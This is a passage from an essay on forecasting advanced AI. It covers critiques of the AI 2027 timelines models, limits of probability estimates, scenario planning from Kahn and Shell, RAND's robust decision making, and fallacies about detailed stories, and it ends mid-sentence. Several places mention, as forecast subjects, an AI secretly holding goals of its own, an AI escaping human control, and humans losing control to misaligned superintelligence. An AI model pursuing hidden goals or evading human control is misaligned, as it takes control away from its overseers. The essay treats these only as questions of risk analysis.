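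Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones by the team, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project, which paid each critic $500, sees such revisions as normal in a young field. A 30% chance is still high enough to justify many precautions, but a planner who used the original 55% would have relied partly on a programming error.

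Lifland and Kokotajlo responded to the charge of borrowed authority by pointing out that their website described the scenario as "informed by" trends and wargames and called the task impossible. They agreed that the graph should have come from the model or had a clearer label. After the critique, they added a warning that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The warning would have been more useful next to the graphs at publication.

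AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model's. Most of the change came from better modelling, not from new evidence about AI. For instance, the old version had ignored that research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Lifland had suspected at publication that the earlier models contained unknown mistakes. Partly for that reason, his own median was 2030, while his preferred model gave December 2028. His intuition seems to have been a useful correction to the model's estimate.

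The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady exponential one, his date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, the date moved to 2030.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reason for the change was test evidence that new models were better than the team had expected. The other was a judgment by Kokotajlo, who cut his estimate of the time horizon required from three years to one because of how impressive he found one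 new model.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including the dispute over the curve. It added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

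More independent support comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). This model leaves out the accelerating time horizon and assumes that AI never quite automates all research work, yet it still reaches 99% automation around 2032. titotal's critique therefore seriously weakens the case for 2027, but does much less to weaken the claim that AI could automate most AI research within a decade.

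### Numbers for events that have never happened

The dispute over the timelines model also raises doubts about forecasting with probabilities. If correcting the equations can move one team's careful estimate by years, probabilities for such events may not mean much.

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, considered three ways to justify a probability and concluded that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

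An inductive estimate comes from past frequencies. A car insurer can use the records of millions of drivers, but no set of past cases resembles the arrival of superintelligence closely enough, and the choice of reference class largely determines the answer. A deductive estimate comes from a well-tested theory, as when the symmetry of a die gives each face a one-in-six chance. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. That leaves subjective estimates, which are personal judgments. These can still be useful if they come from people with a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

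Such a record is hard to build because large relative errors in small probabilities barely affect Brier scores. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster reports q, the error adds 2(p − q)² to their expected score. Saying 40% when the truth is 50% adds 0.02 per question, which becomes visible over a few hundred questions. Saying one in 10,000 when the truth is one in 100 is wrong by a factor of 100 but adds only about 0.0002. If two forecasters gave those two probabilities, a tournament could run for decades without revealing which of them was better.

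RAND, an American research institute, also questioned in 2026 whether skill at forecasting short-term, clear questions carries over to long-term, vague ones. The Good Judgment Project's questions had clear answers within about a year, but the most important questions in *AI 2027*, such as whether an AI secretly has goals of its own, may take many years to resolve and leave people arguing about the answer. Kokotajlo had already accepted in 2019 that the tournament's results were not direct evidence about advanced AI, though he thought its methods were probably good habits for any kind of forecasting.

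### The forecasters' replies

Tetlock and his colleagues have already had a version of this argument with Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*. Taleb and his co-authors dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for the rare disasters that do most of the harm. In their reply, *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers conceded that they expected the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They didn't know how quickly, because nobody had tested it.

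But like the defenders of *AI 2027*, they argue that decisions rest on unstated forecasts anyway. A government that prepares for a pandemic but ignores the theory that a particle collider will destroy the Earth has judged the pandemic more likely. Without some way to tell plausible dangers from implausible ones, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology.

Lifland made a similar point in reply to titotal, who had advised people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed but asked what "extreme uncertainty" meant. He argued that someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years should act very differently from someone who gives even a little weight to the short timelines of people at the leading companies.

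This is a good reply to anyone who claims to do without probabilities, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who can accept that officials have hunches and still object to presenting them as measurements. Suppose a security programme is worth its cost if the chance of a disaster is above 5%. If informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, and none of these people has a relevant track record, averaging the estimates produces a number but doesn't give an official much more reason to act on it.

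A forecasting tournament may be unable to measure anyone's skill at predicting a war between the United States and China, but it can include questions about early warnings, such as small naval clashes that might lead to one. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, especially if the briefers had a proven record. Even a 10% chance would have been enough to justify buying masks.

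Better forecasters would also raise fewer false alarms. Using illustrative figures loosely based on the tournament, Tetlock and colleagues estimate that superforecasters who wanted to catch half of the events that happen would wrongly warn about 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 84% of the events, superforecasters would wrongly warn about 50% of those that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters about 67%. Forecasters can improve this trade-off, but the government has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate to avoid missing a real danger.

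Many questions about AI are of this kind. Test scores and company revenues are public, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a year of such forecasts with the results. A ministry could ask forecasters for the probability that AI will double programmers' output by a certain date, or that a laboratory will report a theft of model weights, and record who was right.

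Deciding which early signs matter still requires an account of how one event might lead to another. Tetlock himself sees a use for people with one big theory and a detailed story to go with it, even though they tend to forecast badly. As Kokotajlo describes his view, they think hard about causes and raise interesting questions, which more cautious forecasters can then evaluate and combine. Someone who doubts the dates in *AI 2027* could still use it this way. Much of its story depends on whether automating programming will speed up AI research as a whole, and forecasters can put a probability on that without accepting the rest.

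## The case for several scenarios and robust plans

Scenario planners want a plan that does acceptably well in several futures. They think it is a mistake to bet on any one, whether it comes from a story like *AI 2027* or from a forecaster's best estimate. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by the RAND analysts Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), compares a single scenario to a one-legged stool, which is useful only as part of a larger structure.

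### From Herman Kahn to Shell

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who wrote about nuclear war, gave the method its name, reportedly taking the word "scenario" from the nearby Hollywood studios when they switched to "screenplay". Nobody had experience of nuclear war, and Kahn thought that imagined wars could provide what he called "ersatz experience", according to Axios' *A new science of prediction*. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), he combined long-run economic trends with descriptions written as if by people living in the future, a mixture similar to that in *AI 2027*. Lempert and colleagues object that such a book offers nothing about the many plausible paths its author left out.

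Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried it on the oil business. Since 1965, Shell had planned with a worldwide system of six-year forecasts that assumed more of the same. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that his team began with two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, and combined them into four scenarios. These were little help because managers already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the strategies for the four scenarios were obvious and conflicted with each other. A later set for Shell's top management had consistent numbers and covered a wide range of futures, but it didn't lead to any decisions either.

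The planners then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground. None of the big exporters had both ample reserves and a pressing need for the money. Demand was still rising fast, so a squeeze on supply was almost certain, though its timing was unclear. Wack calls such near-certain developments "predetermined elements". For example, after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict high water in the towns downstream within days.

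In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, a disruption drove up oil prices by the end of 1975. In the second, there was no disruption, and the planners included it largely to show managers what they would have to believe to expect that outcome. One of these scenarios needed three "miracles". The first was that explorers would find enough new oil in every promising region at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance. With only three independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or less than 3%. Managers liked the presentation, but Wack later found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it.

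By 1973 his team regarded the disruption as certain. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The oil embargo began that October. Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

In Wack's account of 1973, the Shell scenarios that finally changed managers' minds included a confident forecast that oil prices would rise sharply. They left open when prices would rise, by how much, and how producers, consumers and companies would respond. This doesn't fit very well with Harvard Business Review's (2013) description of Shell's scenario planning as never having been about prediction. The lesson for AI may be that planners should look for predetermined elements before uncertainties. For instance, data centres already under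 construction will probably add computing power whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

Shell's account is also one company describing its own success, so it is weak evidence that the method improves decisions in general. According to the magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them. Researchers have tried to test with experiments whether the method improves decisions.

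### Building a set of scenarios

Lempert and colleagues describe a widely used procedure. A group first names the decision it has to make, then lists the outside forces that might affect it and ranks them by how important and how uncertain they are. The forces that rank highest on both counts define the scenarios. The group writes a story for each scenario, checks that every event follows from the ones before it, gives the story a memorable name, and tests its plans against it. Some groups also list early signs that would show which scenario was coming true.

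Suppose a ministry is planning to station inspectors at the leading AI company. It might build four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether AI sharply speeds up AI research, and whether one company stays ahead or many are level. The plan works tolerably in the two scenarios with a single leader. In the other two, the inspectors are watching only one of thirty companies with similar models. The ministry can find this serious weakness without estimating any probabilities, and could fix it by developing tests that inspectors can run at any company.

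Two uncertainties may be too few for AI scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with 25 and kept nine. These include whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. If each has a yes or no answer, there are 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

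Some of CFG's reasons for discarding combinations were effectively forecasts. It ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in any world where AI can't yet automate AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a high enough security priority. This rule alone removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. But governments might well start racing long before such automation arrives, because they expect it.

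CFG also left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose tests for a plan, but it means the scenarios are not a fair sample of possible futures. A reader who sees misuse in every world with powerful open models may conclude that such models always lead to misuse.

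Lempert and colleagues developed an alternative to scenario planning to address two general weaknesses they see in it. First, any choice of a few scenarios is arbitrary and tends to favour stories about a single dramatic event over slow change. Second, the method has no systematic way to compare policies once the scenarios are written.

### Choosing by least regret

The alternative, robust decision making, dates from the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that one of them was working on climate change and the other on how eastern European countries were moving to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could still inform decisions about future wars.

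A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios instead of three or four stories. Each scenario combines one guess about how the world works with one possible strategy. People propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. They then revise the strategy, and the computer searches again. Experts usually work in the opposite order, first predicting the future and then choosing the best response to it.

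To compare strategies, the analysts calculate regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best available policy would have done there:

regret of policy j in future f = (best score any policy achieves in f) − (score of j in f).

The table applies this to three policies for AI security. The scores are invented, run from 0 to 100 and include costs. Regret is in brackets.

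| Policy | Fast: AI automates its own research by 2028 | Gradual: AI spreads over decades | Stall: progress levels off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 (0) | 40 (40) | 10 (80) | 80 |
| Staged programme | 70 (30) | 70 (10) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Wait | 0 (100) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 100 |

A ministry that plans only for the gradual future, because it thinks that one likeliest, will wait. If the fast future happens instead, waiting scores 0 out of a possible 100. To keep its largest regret small, the ministry would choose the staged programme, which means hiring experts and testing models now and agreeing on when to spend more. The staged programme isn't the best policy in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 30 points behind the best one.

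Probabilities can show how far this conclusion holds. If the gradual future is twice as likely as the stall, the staged programme has the highest average score whenever the chance of the fast future is between about 19% and 55%. Two advisers who put that chance at 25% and 50% would therefore both choose the staged programme, despite their large disagreement about AI. Lempert and colleagues recommend checking in this way how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision.

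The check also shows a fault in the least-regret rule: it ignores probability. Waiting does better on average when the chance of the fast future is below 19%, but the rule would still select the staged programme if that chance were one in a million. The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed the rule, discussed this and other problems with it. For example, a view held by one adviser counts as much as a view held by fifty, so anyone can influence the result by insisting on an extreme future.

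Lempert and colleagues use regret as a guide rather than a fixed rule. They look for strategies with small regret across many futures and under several views of what counts as a good outcome, then describe the futures in which the favoured strategy still does badly. Decision makers must then judge whether those futures are likely enough to worry about. This judgement again involves probability, but it is easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

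When the RAND team tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust. They did better with a strategy they called "Safety Valve," which set an environmental target but relaxed it if the cost was too high. Like Safety Valve, robust plans often specify in advance how later decision makers should respond to what they learn.

### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

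RAND researchers have since applied similar thinking to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise their plans around a single date. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed and checked it. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready. An official could treat *AI 2027* the same way, as one demanding case among several.

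The next step is to sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums where countries can coordinate. Others, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

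Sarma and colleagues also tie the timing of each kind of policy to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Support for research and training should continue steadily, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until job losses are measurable, but governments need years to set up retraining and unemployment schemes, so they have to start setting them up earlier.

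Sarma and colleagues accept that being unprepared can do more harm than preparing too early, especially in security. But they warn that this argument could justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from competition, block defensive uses of AI, and prevent research, a loss nobody can measure.

They acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend would come too late if the laboratory leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right. An institute that takes six years to build may look robust, but it would contribute nothing in a world like that of *AI 2027*. Planners therefore need to check how soon a policy would start working as well as how many futures it suits.

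Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as an AI completing several-week software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. However, they doubt that such events should automatically set off a particular response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, people argue about its significance when AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

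This history also shows the danger of leaving everything to judgment at the time, because officials can explain away each milestone as it passes. A reasonable compromise would be to make the review automatic but leave the response open. For example, a government could promise that within thirty days of a trigger, a named committee will publish its decision on whether to change the plan and its reasons.

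### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued at length about whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. Six computer models had produced them from four storylines, which differed in how closely the world cooperated and how much it cared about the environment. The panel declined to give any scenario a probability.

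The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. A city deciding how high to build its sea wall has to weigh a large rise in sea level against a small one. If the experts won't provide odds, the city's engineers will have to make up their own.

Many readers would probably just count scenarios. If 10 of the 40 showed very high emissions, they might infer a 25% chance of that outcome. Adding ten more variations on the same high-emission story would raise the share to 20 out of 50, or 40%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

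Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied for the scenario authors that researchers should study all potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one. Emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and people respond to forecasts. A credible forecast of disastrous emissions might lead governments to cut them, which would make the forecast wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this kind of behaviour largely impossible to predict.

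Politics is another reason to be careful with probabilities. When the evidence allows a wide range of estimates, Lempert and colleagues expect each side to choose the numbers that support the policy it already wants. But leaving out probabilities does not keep politics out of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues also note that the emissions scenarios, as part of a United Nations consensus report, included no deeply unpleasant futures.

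Dessai and Hulme suggested using conditional probabilities. Scientists can estimate how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a certain path, without estimating how likely that path is. This is a good compromise for climate, because physics governs how the planet responds to emissions, but it is less helpful for AI. A forecaster can estimate the chance that AI escapes human control if companies race, but no established theory supports the estimate, and the result still depends heavily on what people decide to do. Schneider's objection therefore remains strong, since a planner with a limited budget can't prepare equally for every scenario and has to rank them.

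Granger Morgan and David Keith made a more damaging criticism in 2008. They argued that detailed storylines usually narrow people's view of the future, although scenario planners say they widen it. The more detail a story contains, the more probable it seems, and the harder it becomes to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. They pointed out that long-range energy projections had been consistently overconfident. Schweizer, who also studied energy scenarios, describes overconfidence as a tendency to discount the extreme possibilities at either end of a distribution.

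If they are right, writing four stories instead of one only reduces the problem. A ministry with four vivid scenarios about American and Chinese laboratories might never consider a crisis that begins with a small company in another country. Robust decision making is less vulnerable because its many computer runs aren't written up as vivid stories. Even so, the runs can only vary factors that someone thought to include in the model.

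### Using forecasts to tell scenarios apart

In a 2020 essay that Axios summarised, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who had co-led the Good Judgment Project, proposed that planners combine scenarios with forecasting. They argued that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while a forecasting question gives "too narrow a glimpse".

They suggested starting with several scenarios and then writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which one was emerging. For the COVID-19 pandemic, one scenario might have been a quick return to normal life and another might have been years of disruption. No president could prepare fully for both. But forecasters could estimate the chance that an effective vaccine would be ready for distribution by the following spring, and if they thought it was low, the government should have planned for the longer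 disruption.

In 2026, RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus developed this idea into a fuller procedure called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. A team agrees on the topic and the decisions at stake, then writes scenarios in the usual way. It breaks each scenario down into the forces that drive it, then into observable signals, and then into questions with clear answers. The team updates the scenarios as forecasts on these questions change. If an answer contradicts one of its main assumptions, the team reconsiders those assumptions. It then briefs policymakers and repeats the process.

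For *AI 2027*, one driving force would be the automation of AI research. A signal might be that companies hire fewer research engineers while publishing more results, and a question might be whether a given company will report by a given date that AI does more than half of its research.

Because there are far too many possible questions, the team keeps those with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers are most likely to improve a decision. The invented policy table above shows how this works. Suppose the ministry gives the fast future a 30% chance. It considers a question to which the answer would be "yes" with 60% probability in the fast future and 10% in the other two. A "yes" raises the chance of the fast future to

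(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%,

which is above 55%, so the ministry should switch to the crash programme. A "no" lowers the chance to 16%, and it should wait. Now suppose the probability of a "yes" is 60% in the fast future and 40% in the others. The two possible answers would move the ministry to 39% or 22%. The staged programme is best in both cases, so the ministry would learn something about AI but nothing that affected this decision.

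Critics doubted that the two methods fit together. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) responded to six commentaries. In several of these, critics questioned whether anyone can attach meaningful numbers to deeply uncertain futures. The combined method at least uses numbers where they are most reliable, on precise questions about the near future. Judging how strongly each answer favours one scenario over another is harder, and forecasters' track records help less with this.

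People are also poor at recognising important events when they happen. Axios notes that no journalist wrote about the original paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR when it came out in 2012. A list of signals for AI could easily miss a comparable development.

Integrated Strategic Forecasting may also be too slow. It is meant to follow the normal policy planning cycle, which takes a year in many governments. In *AI 2027*, an AI that makes a year's progress every week arrives only six months after the first superhuman programmer. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if such capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

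### Preparing for harms nobody predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue instead for resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, including kinds of damage nobody foresaw. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, better email filters will help regardless of which model the criminals used, whereas a safeguard inside one company's model protects people only until the criminals switch to another.

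Many of their proposals would be useful in almost any future, including early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who want to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. A planner who finds *AI 2027* convincing could support all of these as readily as one who expects gradual change.

The two planners would disagree about who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to restrict it to a few trusted organisations, because such policies are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on those few, which might fail. They prefer competition, including openly available models, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one arrives.

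Openness is therefore a timeline-contingent policy in RAND's sense, even though it is part of a resilience programme. Governments can reverse some policies if the evidence changes, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A planner trying to limit regret could start incident reporting and improve software defences now, but decide on each release of a powerful open model only after testing what it can do.

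## How probable a detailed story can be

A long story almost never happens exactly as written, even when every step in it is likely. Critics of *AI 2027* treat this as a reason to discount the scenario, while its defenders reply that the same outcome could happen in other ways. Both are right, because an outcome can be more likely than any one story that leads to it.

### Twenty likely steps

Suppose a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones did. The chance of the whole story is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 95% per step it would be 36%, and at 80% only about 1%.

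The story may still be more probable than any other single story. If each of its 20 steps has a 10% chance of going differently, regardless of what happened before, a particular version with one change has a probability of 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1, or 1.35%, which is a ninth of the original's. But there are 20 versions with one change and 190 with two, and together they are much more probable than the original.

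| Steps that go differently | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 29% |
| Three | 19% |
| Four or more | 13% |

A reader who accepts every probability in the story should expect two steps to fail on average, without knowing which ones.

The modal path, the single most probable sequence of events, can be a poor picture of the future. If every day in April has a 40% chance of rain, regardless of the day before, then "dry" is the best guess for each day, and the most probable month has 30 dry days. Yet the chance of such a month is about one in 4.5 million, and a typical April would have around 12 wet days. A forecaster can predict the number of wet days more reliably than which days will be wet.

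The most likely next step also depends on how finely the author divides the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI acquires the goals its developers intended, and a 10% chance of each of seven unintended goals. The intended goals are the most likely of the eight outcomes if each is listed separately, but they are less likely than the unintended goals combined, which total 70%. The AI 2027 team largely avoided this problem because, as Lifland told AXRP, they settled the big questions before the details.

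They did less well on surprises. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He said it leaves out events such as sudden tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a superpower at war with its neighbour, or a crucial chief executive exposed as a criminal. Adding a few such events would make the story's overall strangeness more realistic, but its details would be less likely to come true because each event is improbable.

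Harms compared the method to planning a building project. People who plan by imagining the most plausible next step, then the next, tend to underestimate how long the work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. He thought surprises would delay AI more than they would hasten it, since a hardware breakthrough can save only a limited amount of time, while a war can cause years of delay. He predicted that *AI 2027* would turn out to be too fast because some unlikely event would slow AI down.

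Harms admires the scenario, and his own most likely timeline has humans losing control in 2028. His criticism is about how to read the plot, and it matters most for the dates.

### Why delays add up

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a smooth story can produce an early date. Five stages must happen one after another, and their lengths are independent. Each length follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 months. This lopsided curve suits durations because they can't be negative but can stretch to years. With sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) set at 0.8, each stage has an 80% chance of taking between about 2 and 17 months.

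| Months | Most likely | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Five stages, adding up the figures above | 16 | 30 | 41 |
| Five stages, the actual total | 32 | 38 | 41 |

If a story gives each stage its most likely length, the last stage ends after 16 months. The true median is 38 months, and the chance of finishing within 16 is only about 1%. Nearly every stage would have to go quickly, and a single long delay could push the total past 16 months. Adding up the stages' medians still gives too short a total, and only their means add up correctly, to the mean of the total.

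The gap depends on the stages being independent. If a single cause, such as the supply of chips, stretched or shrank all five by the same factor, the total would be five times the length of one stage. Its most likely value would be 16 months and its median 30 months, with a 21% chance of finishing within 16 months. Real projects fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

The year in *AI 2027* began as Kokotajlo's median, not as a sum of most likely durations. Lifland and Jurkovic did add up durations in their more detailed model, but they did it properly. They listed seven gaps between an AI that matches the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks and a superhuman coder, such as learning to work without tests that show whether the code is right. They gave each gap a range of lengths and assumed that a long delay in one made long delays in the others more likely. A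 computer then drew a length for each gap and added them up, thousands of times.

This care made a large difference because their ranges were much wider than those in the illustration. Lifland's median estimate for the gap for working without feedback was 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. In a lognormal distribution with that median and range, the most likely length is about two weeks. In his original simulation, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but the most likely year was 2027. The model also included better AI speeding up the later stages, which makes the arrival date earlier. The five-stage illustration leaves out this effect.

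Even a careful model can contain a milder version of the error. The AI Futures Project warns that setting every input to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of the full simulation. Journalists who took a date based on median inputs from the project's website were therefore not quite reporting a forecast.

The story's events after the superhuman coder arrives can be checked in the same way. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this milestone arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and simulates what follows.

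| Milestone | Median in the simulation | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| AI far surpasses the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 |

AI 2027 stays close to the medians for two stages and then runs four months ahead. Its authors' own simulation therefore made superintelligence by December 2027 less likely than not, even with a superhuman coder in March. Four months is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. Stages can therefore be skipped as well as take longer than expected, which Harms's comparison to a building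 project doesn't quite capture.

His objection is stronger when applied to what the forecasts leave out. The original timelines forecast excluded many of the shocks he lists. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Schwarz adds that people who forecast within a model find it hard to consider every factor.

A planner who wants to know what will happen has to account for the shocks that the scenario leaves out. If a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 when nothing interferes, and there is a 25% chance of an interruption long enough to rule that out, the chance falls to 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. This correction matters, but it is far smaller than the drop from the probability of each likely step to the 12% probability of the whole story.

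### Many routes to one outcome

Defenders of scenarios argue that a disaster can be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. Suppose ten stories lead to the same disaster, no two of them can both happen, and each has a 3% chance. Together they give the disaster a 30% chance.

Suppose new evidence rules out one story. The other nine account for 27 of the remaining 97 percentage points, so the disaster is still about 28% likely. Refuting a single detail may lower the chance even less. If Chinese spies don't steal a model in February 2027 but a Chinese company catches up through its own research, the United States and China can end up in the same close race, with the same pressure to cut corners on safety.

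Evidence against something that all the stories share matters more than evidence against a single story. If all ten require AI to speed up AI research, and AI can't do that, the disaster could happen only by a route that nobody thought to list. A critic of *AI 2027* should therefore look for errors in the steps that the alternatives also need, which usually don't include the month of an event or a vote on the Oversight Committee.

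The plot of a scenario can change a lot without changing its ending. Harms, for example, doubted that any company would have a clear lead, that China would have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, and that Agent-4 would exist by September. He expected laboratories to keep releasing their models to attract talent and investors, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain keeps its best models secret. He still concluded that the world was on a path that would probably end in catastrophe.

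This agreement is weaker support than it looks. An ending that survives so many changes may rest on a sound general argument about misaligned superintelligence, but then the support comes from that argument, and the theft and the vote add nothing to it. Someone already convinced of the ending may also find a new way to reach it whenever an old one is ruled out. To tell which is happening, one can ask what observation would make that person think the ending less likely.

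Adding up routes can also mislead, because someone who slightly overrates each of many routes can make almost anything look likely, as the blogger TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If the ten stories each have a 1% chance rather than 3%, the disaster's chance is 10%, not 30%, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% story from a 3% story by intuition. TFD notes that people rarely do the sum openly. They say that "the case is disjunctive", meaning that it could come true in many ways, and leave the reader to assume that the total is large.

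The sum is also correct only if no two routes can both happen. If the ten were independent instead, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

### Burdensome details

In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who co-founded MIRI, warned against accepting a whole package of claims because some of them are well supported. He described a futurist's story in which humanity slides into a war fought with nanotechnology after China refuses to obey an international control agreement, and asked how the futurist knows that it will be China. Every detail makes the story less probable, so a reader should ask where each one came from.

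He suggested counting in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A detail with a 50% chance adds one bit, and a detail with a one in 16 chance, given that the first is true, adds four. The total is five bits, or one chance in 32. People tend to average the two probabilities instead, so a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one.

The theft in *AI 2027* makes a good example. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that someone steals a leading company's weights by the end of 2028. If a theft happens, there is a 50% chance that Chinese spies are responsible, and if they are, a 5% chance that they do it in February 2027. The chance of the event in the story is

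0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.75%.

Good evidence of weak security supports the 30% estimate. The official makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes if that evidence leads them to expect Chinese spies in February. They might, for example, prepare for spies from one country and neglect the risk of a dishonest employee. But the low probability of the February theft doesn't reduce the 30%, and dismissing the threat for that reason would be a worse mistake.

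Richard, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, commented that detailed stories about the future usually mean "something like this will happen", and that many people need an example to grasp an abstract danger. His example was *Frankenstein*, which will never happen as written but makes a clear point about reckless experiments. He conceded that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the substance of the claim. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, pointed out that a detail can be informative. If a story mentions a fairly likely cause that nobody had thought of, readers are right to raise their estimate of the outcome's probability. They should raise it for the outcome in general, and rate the detailed version no more probable than that.

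### The multiple-stage fallacy

A critic can distrust long stories too much. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes this error, in which the critic divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them to get a tiny one. According to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, such arguments may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

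His main example comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, and

0.5⁶ = 1.6%,

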